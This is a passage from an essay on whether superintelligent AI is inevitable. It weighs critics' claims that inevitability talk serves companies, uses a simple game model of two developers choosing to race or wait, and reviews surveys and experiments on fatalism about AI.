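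O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks each company also justifies hurrying by pointing to a Chinese laboratory or a less careful competitor and concluding that slowing down would be reckless. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean "you can't stop us". He expects the public to respond with learned helplessness, a feeling that ordinary people cannot shape technology and must leave it to engineers.

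Belief in inevitability can also embolden people. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Calvinists worked harder because they wanted signs that God had chosen them, though historians dispute this. In *The inevitability fetish*, the blogger jodi7768 similarly argues that telling the public AI is inevitable discourages resistance, while telling investors the same thing assures them that the project is real and worth the risk. The post also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should stop it, and that everyone should build it as fast as possible. Nobody can prevent death forever, for example, but hardly anyone concludes that people should hasten it.

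Hui includes universities in the loop. They train people for the technology industry, whose products and predictions then influence what universities think they should teach. He compares the loop to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's description of an alcoholic, for whom each drink makes the next one seem harmless. Some alcoholics stop only after a serious illness or a car crash, and Hui asks whether people can change direction before something comparable happens.

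Confident predictions can be useful too. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (boyd, 2024) describes research by Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi on scientists and engineers at NASA, who plan space missions as if a long series of future successes were already settled. This helps large teams work together for years despite uncertain funding. NASA's budget and political overseers limit such plans, and boyd worries that AI companies face fewer limits.

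Belief can attract money to a technology that works, but it is no substitute for the technical advances needed to build one. Without faster chips and better learning methods, more enthusiasm would probably not have saved DARPA's ten-year programme to develop thinking machines.

If O'Sullivan's account is right and superintelligence is a self-fulfilling prophecy, then it is not inevitable in the strict sense, because it would not arrive if investors and governments did not believe that it would. It could still be likely, because people may go on believing.

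### Motives and truth

O'Sullivan thinks the fundamental question is who benefits from making people believe that human-level AI is coming. Company leaders who warn of catastrophe while building the technology can present themselves as indispensable to keeping it safe. Weizenbaum similarly wrote in 1972 that the typical essay on computers and society admitted some dangers and then implied that only computer scientists could protect the world from them.

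These motives are a good reason to check what company leaders say, but a claim can serve someone's interest and still be true. A roofer who says a roof will leak would earn money from the repair, but the owner should judge the claim by looking at the roof. Critics have incentives too. According to boyd, dire predictions appeal to the people who fund critics and make "fantastic opinion pieces".

O'Sullivan argues against the forecasts by pointing out that, since the mid-twentieth century, people have kept promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. This is a fair reason to distrust predicted dates, but it is weaker evidence about whether the technology will come at all, since forecasts would also have failed repeatedly if it were only late. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* claims that historians and sociologists of technology now find inevitability "laughable" because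 their studies reveal choices and conflicts at every stage. Such studies are good evidence that people shaped the details of a technology, but they don't rule out that other people would have built something similar.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a related complaint in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, that people who warn about superintelligence treat its arrival as "an article of faith". He thinks ChatGPT led them to shift from asking what would happen if someone built it to asking what would happen when someone did. He compares them to a speaker who lectures on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus* without explaining how anyone could clone one.

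Newport's strongest evidence was that the best coding models struggled to write much beyond simple demonstrations. That evidence is out of date, because AI companies now rely on their models to write much of the code for developing the next ones. One of his readers had a better reply even at the time, writing that nobody can prove a space heater beside the curtains will start a fire, but a sensible person moves it anyway. Likewise, people can prepare for superintelligence because it is plausible, without believing it is certain.

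Many people who warn of takeover do so because they think people can avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban advanced AI research, which would make little sense if takeover were inevitable. An article in Persuasion argued that governments could monitor and enforce such a ban because advanced AI depends on a large industrial process that inspectors can trace. A reader called this naive because a better learning algorithm might produce superintelligence with the equipment companies already use for language models. Even if the reader is right, that would be a reason for despair only if no other form of control could work.

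O'Sullivan's criticism fits company leaders better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposal would shut down much of the companies' research. He shares some of Yudkowsky and Soares's aims, suggesting that international agreements could limit the most dangerous AI research and that developers could be required to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

A frightening forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In the early 1960s, Healey and McNamara expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did. Fear of that future was one reason governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. People are probably more likely to act on a forecast than to give up if it leaves them something they can do.

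### Two developers

A simple example from game theory shows when a belief in inevitability can cause a race. Two developers each decide whether to wait until a powerful AI system is safer or race to build it now, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives invented payoffs for the first developer, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better for it. The second developer's payoffs follow the same pattern.

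| First developer's choice | If the second waits | If the second races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Both developers do better if they both wait than if they both race. What matters is how much a developer gains by racing alone. Suppose first that this gives 3, perhaps because the system is dangerous to its owner too. Let p be the probability, in the first developer's opinion, that the second will race. Its expected payoffs are

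Wait: 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p

Race: 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

Racing is better when 3 − p is greater than 4 − 4p, which means when p is greater than one third.

If each developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will race, waiting is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both wait and each gets 4. Suppose politicians and executives then persuade them that a race is unavoidable, and each raises its estimate to 50%. Waiting is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so both race and each gets 2. The prediction caused the race, since the technology and the payoffs did not change. A developer that doesn't believe the prediction might still race because it expects its rival to believe it.

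Now suppose that racing alone gives 5, perhaps because the winner can take the whole market. Racing is then worth 5(1 − p) + 2p, or 5 − 3p. This exceeds the value of waiting by 1 + p, which is positive whatever p is. Even a developer who is certain that its rival will wait does better by racing. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both waited. Neither speeches about inevitability nor hopeful ones change this outcome, because racing is the better choice at any value of p.

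Game theorists call the version where racing alone is worth 3 a stag hunt, and the version where it is worth 5 a prisoner's dilemma. Trust can be enough to keep both developers waiting in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs. If a government imposes a fine of 1.5 on any developer that races, racing alone is worth 3.5 and racing together is worth 0.5. Racing is then the better choice only if the rival is more than 50% likely to race, so beliefs matter again. With a fine above 2, waiting is always better. The race in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore inevitable only while nobody is able and willing to impose such a fine.

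Waiting becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose a single racer would spoil the benefits of waiting, and a developer has eight rivals, each with an independent 5% chance of racing. The chance that at least one of them races is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. This is just above the one-third threshold, so the developer should race even though it expects each rival to wait.

Claims about the prize can affect the decision to race as much as claims about rivals. O'Sullivan notes that people often say the winner of the contest between the United States and China will dominate the world permanently. Anyone who accepts this will put a higher value on racing alone. If that value rises from 3 to 3.9, a 5% chance that the rival will race is enough to justify racing. Above 4, racing is justified even if the rival certainly won't race. Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to lower that value. If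 any superintelligence would kill everyone, a developer gains nothing by building it first, whatever its rival does.

### Which version is closer to the truth

Determinists such as Vinge and the Mechanize founders think the real payoffs resemble the prisoner's dilemma, because the advantages of AI are too large for anyone to pass up. Critics such as O'Sullivan think that fear of rivals drives much of the competition, or that governments could change the payoffs if they wanted to.

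Companies' racing doesn't show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that expects its rivals to race will race in either. Their willingness to sign an enforceable agreement to wait would also be little evidence, since in both games waiting together is better than racing together. The best test would be for a leading developer to stop visibly for a long time while its rivals remained free to continue. In a stag hunt, the rivals would stop too once they were confident that it would not restart, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would use the opportunity to get ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short for a good test, especially as its other research is continuing.

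Evidence about what a developer gains from leading would also help. If followers can copy a new system within about three months, a developer that races alone may have little time to profit from its lead, but if AI speeds up AI research enough for leads to grow, racing alone could be worth far more. Researchers could measure how many customers, employees and investors a company loses when it waits. Companies' internal records might show whether managers raced because they feared a particular rival or because they expected to profit even if that rival stopped.

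The answer may differ between companies and governments. A company might be content with a smaller share of a safe market, while a government that fears military defeat might find second place unacceptable. The answer may also change as people learn more about the dangers.

### What surveys and experiments have found

There is little direct evidence on whether believing superintelligence is inevitable changes what people do. The closest experiment concerned a different kind of fatalism. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) asked roughly 500 American adults with management experience to decide whether fictional companies should use AI for hiring and lending. In each case the algorithm treated men and women unequally, though less so than the process it would replace.

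Between the two cases, a third of the participants, chosen at random, read an article arguing that AI can never be free of bias. Another third read one arguing that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than people, and the rest read nothing. The fatalistic article lowered recommendations to adopt AI by 0.28 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, while the other article raised them by 0.19. Readers of the fatalistic article also thought lawsuits were more likely, and showed some signs of being less interested in how the existing process performed.

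So a claim that something is unavoidable can change decisions, at least hypothetical ones. After reading that bias was unavoidable, these managers became more inclined to reject the AI, as they were free to do, rather than more passive. The article did not clearly persuade them that the bias was harder to fix, so fear of lawsuits may explain their decisions better than fatalism. But someone who believes superintelligence itself is unavoidable may see nothing to reject. The managers' lack of interest in alternatives is closer to what O'Sullivan fears, though Cowgill and colleagues found it only in some of their analyses.

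Research on public campaigns offers less direct evidence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Fatalism could explain this, but so could disbelief or a feeling that extinction is too remote to worry about.

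Pessimism does not seem to stop people from wanting action. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a national survey in which 42% of Americans expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade and only 17% expected a positive effect. Yet 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. But people who call for regulation in a survey may do nothing to bring it about, and people who expect bad effects may not think they are unavoidable.

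A better experiment would give everyone the same account of when superintelligence might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and vary only whether they are told it is bound to happen. Researchers could then see who signs a petition, gives money or accepts a job at an AI company. They could also have AI developers play the game of racing and waiting for real money, after reading an article that presents a race as either unavoidable or a matter of choice. If the article changed their choices only when racing alone paid 3, that would support the game's prediction about when claims of inevitability matter.
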